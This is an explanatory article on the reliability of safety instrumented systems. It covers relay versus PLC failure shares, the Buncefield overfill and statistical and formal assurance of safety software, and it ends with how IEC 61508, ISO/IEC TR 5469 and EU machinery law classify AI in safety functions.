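| Design | Switches | Logic | Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired, one switch | 77% | Under 0.1% | 23% |
| Hardwired, two switches | 1% | Under 0.1% | 99% |
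| Generic PLC, two switches | Under 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| Safety PLC, two switches | 1% | 10% | 89% |

These shares of the calculated PFDavg assume that the switches and breaker contribute the same amount in each two-switch design. Replacing the safety PLC with a wire would remove only about a tenth of the total, whereas a better breaker could remove much more. Sammarco notes that sensors and final elements usually have the highest hardware failure rates in a safety system. For most plants that already use a safety PLC, better valves and more frequent valve tests should therefore reduce random failures more than a return to relays. The generic PLC is the exception because its logic contributes the largest share of the PFDavg.

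Unlike predictions made from component lists, field data include failures that nobody expected. Some of these are systematic, as when one badly installed transmitter fails repeatedly, and analysts have to decide whether to count those failures as one problem or many. But field data make it hard to compare technologies fairly. Engineers tend to use relays for small functions and PLCs for large ones, so a lower failure rate for relay logic might only reflect the smaller functions it performs.

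### What incident reviews can add

Incident reviews trace accidents and near misses to their causes, so they can include the errors missing from Sammarco's calculation. His 2005 guide analyses 100 mishaps with programmable mining equipment in the United States and two Australian states between 1995 and 2001. Fifteen had no known cause. Among the rest, random failures led systematic ones by about 7 percentage points of the total, which implies roughly 46 random and 39 systematic failures. Sammarco suggests that many of the unexplained mishaps may have been systematic, since they left no broken part to find. If all 15 were, systematic failures would be the majority.

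Design errors accounted for half of the systematic failures, and maintenance or repair for another 40%. Sensors, including switches, accounted for the largest share of the random failures. The study can't show whether hardwired machines would have had fewer mishaps, because all the equipment was programmable and the design errors included hardware as well as software.

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reviews 34 incidents and traces 44% of them to specification. HSE left the analysis unchanged from the first edition in 1995 and maintains that the findings still apply despite advances in technology.

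Coding mistakes would fall mainly under design and implementation or later changes, which together account for about 12 of the incidents. Even if software caused all 12, which is unlikely, removing it would not have prevented the other 22.

This is decent evidence that good specifications matter more than the choice of logic. However, software makes it easy to ask for complicated functions, which are harder to specify, so some of the specification errors might not have arisen if the designers had been limited to a few relays. The review also covers only incidents, and we can't calculate a failure rate from 34 incidents without knowing how many systems ran safely and for how long.

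### The level switch at Buncefield

In December 2005, the last automatic protection on a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, failed without any software fault. The official account of the underlying causes is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two regulators that jointly oversaw major hazards in England and Wales.

A pipeline was filling Tank 912 overnight. A gauge sent the level to a screen in the control room, and an independent high-level switch was meant to close the pipeline valves if the tank became too full. The accident developed as follows:

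1. At 3:05 on 11 December the gauge stuck. The display stopped rising while the tank continued to fill.
2. The gauge's three alarms stayed silent, because the reading never reached the levels that would trigger them.
3. The petrol reached the high-level switch, which did nothing.
4. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread to a diameter of about 360 metres.
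5. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01. This started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody was killed, partly because the explosion happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

The switch was simple. As the tank filled, its floating lid would lift a hanging weight, raising a magnet that operated a set of contacts. Technicians could test the switch by raising an outside lever to imitate a full tank. In normal use, a padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The lever could also drop to a lower position, which was useful only when the same model served as a low-level alarm. On a high-level switch, that position disabled the device.

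TAV Engineering, which designed the switch, did not make the padlock's purpose clear to its customers. Motherwell Control Systems, which installed it, apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and left it off. After each test, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it.

The usual PFDavg formula would have missed this fault entirely, because it assumes that a test finds any hidden fault and leaves the equipment working. At Buncefield the test itself could disable the switch. The next test would not have revealed the problem either, since raising the lever would set off the alarm wherever the lever had been a moment before. If a test leaves a switch disabled with probability q, then

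PFDavg ≈ q + λτ / 2

Testing more often reduces only the second term. If technicians leave the lever down after one test in 20, the switch will fail on at least 5% of demands, however reliable its parts are.

The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. Nobody found the cause, and the defect log did not record the failures. All three alarms depended on this gauge, so in a LOPA they could count as one layer at most. Supervisors relied on the alarms to control filling and sometimes let the level pass the highest one, which brought the petrol close to a switch that did not work.

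Programmable equipment might have alerted the supervisors before the tank overflowed. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level reading did not match the amount of fuel going in. But the computer system on site also had defects. Its screen had a red emergency stop button that several supervisors believed would close the tank valves, although nobody had ever connected it.

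Buncefield disproves the idea that a simple device is safe because engineers can list its failure modes. TAV could have identified the lever's lower position as a danger, but the people who tested the switch did not know about it. One accident can't show how often hardwired protections fail, or whether a safety PLC would have done better under the same management. Buncefield led to new British benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown, which HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* traces to a joint group's final report in 2009. TAV also fitted a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on anyone remembering to fit a padlock.

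## Can safety software be given a failure probability?

The calculated PFDavg of a programmable trip in a process plant leaves out software errors, as Sammarco's results do. Engineers develop the program in a SIL 2 trip using the methods that IEC 61508 lists for that level, and assume that it is reliable enough. Supporters of graded rigour accept that assumption, while critics want evidence from the finished program.

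### The dispute over SILs for software

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, sees "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates that a SIL implies. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, says the techniques were chosen by value judgement. He adds that a team may follow them carefully and still miss the SIL, and that a team that reached it could not prove that it had.

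In *Software Safety* (2001), John McDermid of the University of York looked for evidence that risk falls as the level rises. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) quotes his verdict on the assumption that stricter processes produce software that fails less often: "At minimum the assumption seems questionable." He did not consider his assessment conclusive. Good data are scarce because software failures are hard to detect in accidents and failure data are commercially sensitive (Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, *Software Safety Arguments*).

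Bishop does give data from one project that followed a SIL 1 process. The developers wrote 200,000 lines of code and found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. From the rate at which they were still finding faults, Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous ones remained. He then applied a formula for the worst failure rate to expect:

λ ≤ N / (eT)

where N is the number of faults left, T is the hours of realistic testing and e is about 2.718. After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours at worst. SIL 1 in continuous operation allows no more than one in 100,000 hours. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the formula may be pessimistic, but even Bishop's most optimistic estimate was only 14,000 hours.

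With the same methods, Bishop expects a smaller program of 10,000 lines to still contain only about 0.05 dangerous faults, or one fault in every 20 such programs. That meets SIL 1 if the developers test the program for 10,000 hours. The technique tables don't account for program size, although a million-line program will contain far more faults than a thousand-line one. The effect of size favours the plant's own trip program, which is usually short, over the much larger software inside the controller.

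Defenders reply that the tables support a judgement and are not meant as measurements. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* cites a note in IEC 61508-1 that engineers can generally demonstrate the numerical targets only for random hardware failures. Peter Ladkin, a safety engineer in Bielefeld, says that the standard deliberately leaves out probabilities of systematic failure and instead uses systematic capability, which is not a number (*What do we know about software reliability?*, 2020). Although he criticises the standard's statistics, he calls the idea of allowing a higher claim when more techniques are used "sort of right".

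The reply is fair to the text of the standard but does not cover how plants use it. If a LOPA team enters a failure probability of 0.01 for a trip and the trip's program adds further failures, the calculated accident frequency is too low. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) makes a similar point about railway signalling, where users reasonably expect the numbers in the standards to hold for all unsafe failures. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue that the software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function and that showing it has been met should be routine, but they know of very few cases where anyone has done so.

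The York researchers propose a middle course, in which developers base their safety argument on evidence about the software. If a trip must act within 500 milliseconds, an analysis of the program's longest possible running time is direct evidence of whether it will. Records of staff competence and version control only show that the analysis is trustworthy. This approach gives an assessor better grounds for a judgement, but it still doesn't produce a failure probability.

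### How a fixed program can fail at random

Some engineers reject the idea of a failure probability for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software has no wear or corrosion to model, and that its reliability is either 1 or 0.

But the trip program that mishandles high pressure when two transmitters send invalid readings does have a failure probability. If one demand in 500 arrives with two invalid readings, the program contributes 0.002 to the PFDavg. Its failures are random because the demands are, even though the program is deterministic. Bev Littlewood of City University London has defended this view since 1973. He places the main uncertainty in "software's interaction with the world" outside it (Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*).

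This answers the objection in principle. It also means that the probability applies to a program only in a particular plant, because the same program would fail more often in a plant with worse transmitters.

### Counting failure-free demands

Suppose a program fails on each demand with probability p, independently of what happened on earlier demands. The chance that it survives n demands in a row is

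(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A long run of successes is therefore unlikely if p is large. To claim a given p with confidence 1 − a, engineers need a run so long that a program with that failure probability would survive it with a chance of only a. Setting e^(−pn) equal to a gives

n ≈ −ln(a) / p

−ln(a) is about 3 for 95% confidence (a = 0.05) and about 4.6 for 99% confidence (a = 0.01). The last column of the table assumes that a test rig simulates one demand every 30 seconds.

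| Claimed failure probability | Demands at 95% | Demands at 99% | Time to simulate the 95% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 46 | 15 minutes |
| 0.01 | 300 | 460 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 25 hours |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10 days |

The program must handle all these demands without a failure. If it fails once and nobody changes it, the number of demands needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than 0.001 rises from 3,000 to about 4,700. In practice the developers will correct the fault, and the count starts again because the corrected program is a new version.

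A trip with one demand a year would need 300 years in service to support a claimed failure probability of 0.01, and 3,000 years to support 0.001. Pooling experience from many plants shortens the wait, since 1,000 identical trips would have 3,000 demands in three years. But the trips would have to run the same program under similar conditions, and each plant writes its own trip program. Pooling is more realistic for the software that a manufacturer builds into every controller of a given model.

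Annex D of IEC 61508-7, an informative guide to such calculations, is stricter than the table above. It gives a figure of 30,000 failure-free demands for SIL 3 at 95% confidence because it uses the lower limit of the SIL 3 band, 0.0001, where SIL 4 begins. Only 3,000 would be needed to show that the failure probability is below 0.001, the band's upper limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, fault the annex's table for giving a lower limit as well as an upper one. A user needs to know only that the failure probability is below some limit.

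### What simulated demands must get right

Simulation makes it practical to run the required number of tests. British nuclear engineers have used it for safety systems, and according to Littlewood and Strigini, statistical testing eventually demonstrated a failure probability of 0.001 for the computerised main protection system at Sizewell B. That target was modest because the reactor also had a hardwired second system. By the arithmetic above, a process plant could test a SIL 2 trip program in an afternoon, but the result would mean little unless the tests met several conditions.

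The simulated demands have to resemble the real ones. A rig that always raises the pressure smoothly, with three healthy transmitters, would never expose the fault with invalid readings. Engineers need to know how often each kind of demand occurs, including slow leaks, sudden blockages and upsets that begin with a broken sensor. For a new process, they have to guess many of these frequencies.

Some conditions are easy to overlook. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run without failure for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini call omitting such dates a textbook sampling mistake. They are right, but someone first has to realise that the date matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS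 jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

Each test must also be independent of the ones before it. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that such runs are not independent trials, and that testers should reset the memory before each one. His example is a reactor shutdown device that returns to the same initial state after every shutdown command. But a safety PLC may run for years between demands. If testers restart it before every simulated demand, they learn only how a freshly started controller behaves. To account for long running times, they would have to start some tests with memory contents from a long-running controller, or the plant would have to restart its controller regularly.

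Finally, the testers must detect every failure. For a simple trip, they can calculate in advance whether the valve should close and by when. This is harder for a program with many interacting functions, because the correct answers come from a reference program that may contain errors too.

Annex D also describes a test of whether a trip acts at the right values. Testers space inputs evenly across the whole range to measure how accurately the program's limits are set. For two inputs and an accuracy of 1%, the annex specifies 10,000 tests. Three pressure transmitters would need a million, which would take about 28 hours at ten tests a second. This is a practical way to find a misplaced limit, but it does not give a failure probability, because real demands are not spread evenly over all possible readings.

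### Proven in use

For pre-existing software, such as an operating system, Annex D lets a company count past operation in place of tests. The IEC text from 2000 sets these main conditions:

- The version must be identical to the one with the history.
- The inputs must occur in a similar pattern.
- Users must have had an effective system for reporting failures.
- The statistical assumptions, such as independence, must hold.

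On this basis, software built to SIL 1 might later qualify for SIL 2.

Ladkin and Littlewood consider Annex D sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors have told Ladkin of many developers who want to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL. In a typical case, a client has logged 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. That is about three times the hours needed to show a failure rate below the upper limit of SIL 3, but only a third of the number given in the annex.

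The two authors' main objection would apply however many hours the client had logged. An operating system reacts to everything that has happened since it started, so one trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and its input is the whole sequence of events in that time. Such a sequence will almost never recur exactly, so past runs are weak evidence of how future ones will go. The Linux kernel also leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers, so successive runs don't begin in the same state.

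Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that the pattern of inputs be identical, whereas Annex D uses the word "similar". Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a certain combination of inputs switches on. That combination never appears in the supplier's records, but the new plant occasionally produces it, and each time the software stops doing its job.

Strict identity would rule out almost every real case. A simple bound shows how much similarity a claim needs. If a share q of the new plant's demands are of a kind missing from the records, the software might fail on all of them, so the failure probability could be as high as

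p + q

where p is the figure that the records support. For a SIL 1 claim, engineers can tolerate a few unfamiliar demands in every hundred. For SIL 3, they would have to show that fewer than one demand in 1,000 is unfamiliar, which few plants could do.

The result of one worked example in Annex D is also very sensitive to guesses. A program has run 7.5 million times. Its users estimate that one run in 100 counts as an independent test and that 4,000 different tests would cover everything the program does. From these figures, the annex calculates a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that some part remains untested. If complete coverage took 40,000 tests, about 6,000 of them would never have been run.

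The third edition will revise the annex. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the new part 7, lists new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use", but mentions no change in the amount of evidence required. Better explanations would address part of the criticism, since Ladkin and Littlewood complain mainly that the annex does not make clear what users must establish before applying the formula.

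### Claims beyond the reach of testing

For functions that work continuously, the same formula gives hours instead of demands. SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine. Showing that a low-demand function meets SIL 4 takes only 30,000 realistic demands, so the same level can require very different amounts of evidence.

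Some aircraft systems must meet a target of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli of NASA estimated that testing for this would take 114,155 years, which is a billion hours. Testing to 95% confidence would take three times as long. Habli and colleagues report that Butler and Finelli considered the problem insoluble whether or not testers can look inside the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warned that requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limits of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Good design might produce software that meets these requirements, but nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time, and Littlewood and Strigini did not expect better statistics to help.

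Habli and colleagues put the practical limit of testing before release at one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. For protection systems that act on demand, the British nuclear limit of one failure in 10,000 demands is also close to what a patient team could test. Most process trips fall within these limits, since few need better than SIL 3.

A long service record can provide evidence of a failure rate after deployment. Short added up the operating time of railway equipment claimed to meet SIL 4, including signal interlockings, which prevent conflicting train movements, and on-board train control units. He estimated 710 million hours with no known accident caused by an unsafe failure. He then assumed one accident for the calculation, which gave a rate of 1.4 per billion hours. The 95% formula gives an upper bound of about 4 per billion hours.

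This is an impressive record, but unsafe failures rarely cause accidents. If a signal wrongly shows green when no train is near, the failure may go unreported. Short knew of two or three unsafe failures from first-hand accounts, one of them during testing before the system entered service. His data also include no systems built to lower levels, so they can't show whether the extra rigour made the difference, which was McDermid's question.

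Daniels and Tudor make a similar case for DO-178, the aviation software standard. They report that software developed to the standard has never caused an airliner to be destroyed in passenger service by failing to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinary, but point out that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument. To use it for a new aircraft, one would have to show that earlier systems consistently met the target and that they did so because they followed the standard.

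### What formal proof can settle

Testing samples a program's behaviour, whereas a formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. For the example vessel, engineers might prove that whenever at least two of three valid readings exceed the limit, the program switches off the output within a fixed number of cycles. The proof would cover rare combinations of readings that tests might miss. Daniels and Tudor therefore recommend proof wherever practicable, supported by tests or simulation.

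They cite a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick on six automotive functions with 48 planted errors. Human reviewers, an established checking tool and a tool called Modelworks each found all 48. Modelworks also found an error that nobody had planted and took 60 to 80% less time. Tudor works for D-RisQ, which makes Modelworks, so the time savings need independent confirmation.

Formal proofs of software have long been rare because they take so much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after correcting bugs it had found. A computer can check every step of these proofs, so users don't have to trust the AI's reasoning.

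This changes the economics of proof. A trip program written in a restricted language without loops should be far easier to verify than most general-purpose libraries, so proof could become normal at SIL 2 and SIL 3 as well as SIL 4. But a proof establishes only the property that someone chose to state. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A trip program with the same guarantee might still fail to close the valve when it should.

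Proof also leaves some doubt about its assumptions. The compiler may translate the code wrongly, or the processor may not behave as the proof assumes. Littlewood and John Rushby, whose work Daniels and Tudor cite, suggested treating a program as "possibly perfect" and estimating the probability that it contains no relevant fault at all. Suppose assessors think there is a 1% chance that a dangerous fault has survived, and that such a fault would affect at most one demand in 100. The program's failure probability is then at most

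0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This could support a stronger claim than testing alone. But the 1% is still a judgement, and engineers have little data to check it against.

A proof that software meets its specification does not show that the specification is safe. Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust because its requirements called for weight on both main landing gear legs first. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software also did what its requirements stated, and pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. A proof that the code met its requirements would have succeeded in all three cases.

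Formal methods can find some errors in a specification, such as two requirements that contradict each other or a combination of readings for which it defines no action. They can also use a mathematical model of the vessel to check whether the pressure could ever exceed 50 bar with the trip in place. But then the model must be correct too. If corrosion has weakened the vessel so much that it would burst at 45 bar, the proof will still succeed, and only an inspection of the vessel can reveal the mistake.

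## What the functional safety standards say about AI

Reviews, tests and proofs check a program against a specification. Much of a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from data rather than a specification, and IEC 61508-3 has no rules for developing software that way. The technique tables in the 2010 edition mention artificial intelligence only once, in a row that some engineers read as a general ban.

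ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, goes into much more detail. It sorts AI by whether known methods can assure it and by how closely it is involved in a safety function. The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts part of this scheme.

### The 2010 entry on fault correction

Row 5 of table A.2 in part 3 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the techniques for software architecture. The table makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and marks the technique "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4, so a developer who uses it at those levels has to justify the choice to an assessor.

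Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a short blog post from early 2018, omits the words "fault correction" from this row and presents it as a rule that AI is "not recommended at any SIL level greater than SIL 1". The mistake is easy to make because a search of the tables for AI finds only this row. The post's main objection to AI is that it is too complex. It also reports finding no mention of AI in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and concludes that in theory the advice would extend to cars.

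The catalogue of techniques in part 7 describes AI much more narrowly. The 2000 edition covers AI systems that forecast faults from trends, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision. Their rules might come directly from the specification, so engineers could check them against it. The entry cites a 1986 conference paper on exception handling and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules written by people. It therefore concerns a rule-based program that repairs a safety system while it runs, and does not describe a model that learns from data.

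The neighbouring rows also cover ways to keep a system working after a fault, such as dynamic reconfiguration. A note refers to a warning that safety systems should normally discard faulty data, because only some errors can be corrected properly. On the example vessel, a program that guesses the true pressure from a corrupted reading might guess too low. If it discards the reading instead, it can treat the corruption as a reason to trip. This is a sensible argument against self-repair of any kind, but it is mostly irrelevant to whether a neural network may be used to recognise a dangerous rise in pressure.

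Elsewhere in the catalogue, IEC describes the "safety bag", an independent computer that stops the main one from doing anything unsafe. The only reference given is a 1986 paper, *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*, so the committee probably did not intend to keep all AI out of safety systems.

The text thus supports the narrow reading. The broad reading still often gives the right result, because a neural network in a SIL 2 trip would also have to satisfy the other rows. TR 5469 goes through the tables one by one and finds coding standards, for example, "very difficult" to apply to a learned model. Formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

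The choice of reading matters more for simple models. Suppose engineers predict the vessel's pressure from its flow and temperature using a linear formula with hand-set coefficients. TR 5469 counts linear functions among AI models. The formula can go into a SIL 2 trip like any other calculation on the narrow reading, but on the broad one the engineers would have to defend it to an assessor merely because it is classed as AI.

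### Three technology classes

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints TR 5469 unchanged. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a company could claim to meet. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI, but does not name them.

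The technology class depends on what engineers can show about the AI:

- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give it the properties needed for safety.
- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap.

Under these definitions, the same technique can fall into different classes. A model with a few parameters can be Class I if engineers set them by hand or analyse and verify the learned values afterwards. A large neural network usually has too many parameters for that. Whether it belongs in Class II or III depends on the application and the available methods, so new research could move an unchanged model from III to II.

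One component may also contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's calculations are ordinary software, which a developer can review under IEC 61508-3. The network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. A certificate for the libraries would show that they calculate correctly, but not that the network's weights are right.

### Six usage levels

The other axis describes where the AI is used and what it can affect.

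| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make the function's decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make those decisions |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
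| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

Level C includes AI that changes how often the safety function has to act. It also includes AI that provides extra risk reduction, as long as the risk would still be acceptable if the AI failed. The examples of segregation for level D are a sandbox and a hypervisor, which both confine a program so that it cannot interfere with others on the same computer.

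Combining the two axes gives the following table. TR 5469 calls it an example of a classification scheme.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing standards | An appropriate set of requirements, from existing standards and additional methods | No known methods that reduce the risk enough |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

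Class III AI therefore has a recognised route only at level D, where the safety function doesn't depend on the AI. At levels A1 to C, according to a footnote, the table covers only AI that stops learning before it goes into service, so AI that continues to learn during operation is possible only at level D, whatever its class.

The table contains no SILs. Its entry for a Class II model is the same for a SIL 1 trip, a SIL 3 trip, a diagnostic or a design tool. According to a footnote, the requirements are expected to differ between usage levels, but developers are left to work them out. The plant's risk analysis still determines the required SIL, since TR 5469 holds that the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. But IEC 61508 also specifies which techniques a developer should use at each SIL, and the table does not.

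### Four examples on the vessel

| Example | Usage level | Technology class |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network closes the inlet valve when it predicts overpressure | A1 | II or III |
| A learned model warns technicians that the shutdown valve is becoming sluggish | A2 | I, II or III, depending on the model |
| A language model writes the trip program | B1 | II or III for the tool, but possibly I for the code |
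| A neural network adjusts the outlet valve as part of the BPCS | C, or D if segregated | II or III |

The learned trip decides by itself whether to close the valve, so it is A1. Its developers can use it only if they find methods that put it in Class II.

The learned diagnostic is A2 as long as it only advises people, but it would arguably become A1 if it could shut the plant down by itself. Its importance also depends on the rest of the design. If technicians test the valve every year anyway, a missed warning may do little harm. It could do more harm if the plant has extended the test interval to five years because its staff rely on the diagnostic. A note in TR 5469 allows for this by making the evaluation depend on whether a diagnostic is critical to safety or one minor contributor among many.

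The code-writing tool is B1 because the trip program it helps create will act automatically. The tool is hard to assure, but the program may be a short ladder diagram that engineers can review, test and prove like any other. Under TR 5469, engineers can treat a learned model as Class I if they can analyse and verify the result, and the same reasoning should apply to generated code.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will contain new rules for such tools. In the 2025 draft of part 4, IEC defines "direct verification" as checking a tool's output without relying on another software tool, and "indirect verification" as checking it with the help of one. An engineer who compares the generated diagram with the specification by hand verifies it directly. Running the diagram in a simulator is indirect verification, so the simulator also has to be trustworthy.

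The learned controller is at level C because it can change how often the trip has to act. In the earlier calculation, the pressure passed the limit once in five years and an accident happened once in 10,000 years. If the new controller let the pressure pass the limit once in two years and the figures for the trip and relief valve stayed the same, the frequency would be

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00025 per year

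or one accident in 4,000 years, even though nobody had touched the trip or the relief valve.

This creates a problem for Class III controllers, even though the BPCS doesn't have to meet IEC 61511. TR 5469 provides no method for Class III at level C. To claim level D, the plant has to show that the controller cannot affect the safety function. Running it on a separate computer is not enough if it can still drive up the pressure. The definition of level D also requires control of the controller's behaviour, which means some kind of conventional supervision.

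### How the worked examples reach Class II

TR 5469 analyses two A1 examples and places both in Class II. One is a car that uses a neural network to interpret camera images, and the other is a warehouse robot that stops when something gets too close. The robot's network turns camera images into a map of distances. Ordinary software then builds a three-dimensional view from the map, checks for a safety violation and signals the motor to stop if it finds one. Only the network and its distance map need special treatment, because existing standards cover the rest.

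The classification procedure splits an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data and human knowledge, and producing outputs.

1. Developers choose the properties that matter at each stage. For the robot, these include robustness to disturbed images and good performance in a warehouse that differs from the training environment.
2. They break each property down into specific questions. For verifiability, one question is what counts as a correct output.
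3. They look for methods that address each question, such as statistical analysis or an independently reviewed test.
4. They set acceptance criteria and combine them in an overall argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

If developers can find suitable methods for all the properties, the AI is Class II. This process is useful because developers have to write down what they don't know about the model. But the examples are not demanding. The robot example shows the analysis only for verifiability, with a note that the same analysis applies to the other properties. Its criteria include "test plans" and "predetermined stopping criteria", but give no values that a network would have to reach.

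The car example similarly describes in detail how developers specify the training data, including a third annotator who checks a random 10% of the images. It does not show how much this reduces the chance that the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

Class II means only that engineers know of methods to try, not that a particular model has passed them or that passing them would justify SIL 2. Customers therefore learn little about a network's reliability when a manufacturer advertises it as "Class II".

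### Technology classes in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 covers what it calls "software technology classes", but the 2025 drafts differed on which classes were in scope.

IEC's draft of part 1 applied the standard alone to Class I software. For Class II, it combined the standard with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification then in preparation. The draft did not cover Class III software, but a note allowed SILs for hardware that runs software of any class. A chip maker could therefore claim SIL 3 for a processor that runs neural networks, but the claim would cover only the processor and would not make a network running on it fit for a SIL 3 trip.

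The corresponding sentence in IEC's draft of part 3 ran two words together, listed Classes I, II and III, and omitted the condition that Class II needs additional requirements, although a note mentioned TS 22440 as a source of further details. Read literally, the sentence brought Class III software fully into the standard. This was more likely an editing error than a policy, because TR 5469 had found no adequate methods for such software and the part 3 draft did not offer any in its scope. The two drafts also gave different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes.

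IEC has yet to release the final text, but it has published a summary of the changes. For part 1, IEC lists a clarification of the scope on "'artificial Intelligence' (software technology class)", human factors and security. According to IEC, the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to external guidance. The two clauses it cites for the analysis concern human factors and security, so for AI there are probably only the references. That would fit the part 1 draft, which takes its detailed rules for Class II from TS 22440. It is unclear from the summary whether those rules will be binding under IEC 61508 or only recommended.

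For part 3, IEC's summary has no entry on AI. It mentions a separate annex on "data driven systems", but the term may not mean machine learning here. In functional safety, it has usually referred to ordinary software that users adapt with tables of data, such as the layout of a railway line.

The old row on fault correction may remain. TR 5469 reported that this row and the one on dynamic reconfiguration were under review, but neither the summary for part 3 nor IEC's list for part 7 mentions a change to the fault correction row. If it stays, readers could still mistake it for a general ban, although the new scope would make that reading much harder to defend.

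### TS 22440 and its unfinished parts

Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO and IEC registered the first two parts as projects in May 2024. According to BSI, the British standards body, experts from the AI committee and from the subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 are writing the series jointly, which should help keep it consistent with IEC 61508.

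The series covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, part 1 will set requirements for properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, and developers are meant to use it with functional safety standards. It thus supplements IEC 61508, so a developer of a learned trip would still have to derive a SIL from the plant's risks, meet the hardware rules and control changes.

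According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of TS 22440 part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and a committee draft normally needs at least one more ballot before publication. The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027. If TS 22440 is not finished by then, the standard will direct developers of Class II software to a specification that is not yet final. The examples in part 3 matter because those in TR 5469 leave so much open about how strong the evidence has to be.

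### The EU rule on self-evolving safety components

Standards of this kind are usually voluntary, but the EU's Machinery Regulation is law. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories of higher-risk products need a third-party conformity assessment. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists such components among the additions to the old directive's high-risk list.

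An outside body has to examine the design of these components, approve the maker's quality system or verify each unit, so makers cannot declare compliance based only on their own production checks. The rule covers machinery, so it would apply to the warehouse robot's protective stop if the stop counts as self-evolving. The vessel's overpressure trip would mostly come under separate EU law on pressure equipment.

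The regulation's effect depends on what "self-evolving" means. The most natural reading is that the component's behaviour changes while it is in use. Cristal Standards (2025) argues for a broader reading, under which most machine-learning components qualify even if they stop learning before installation. On this view, the evolution takes place during training, and regulators want to control the resulting complexity and unpredictability.

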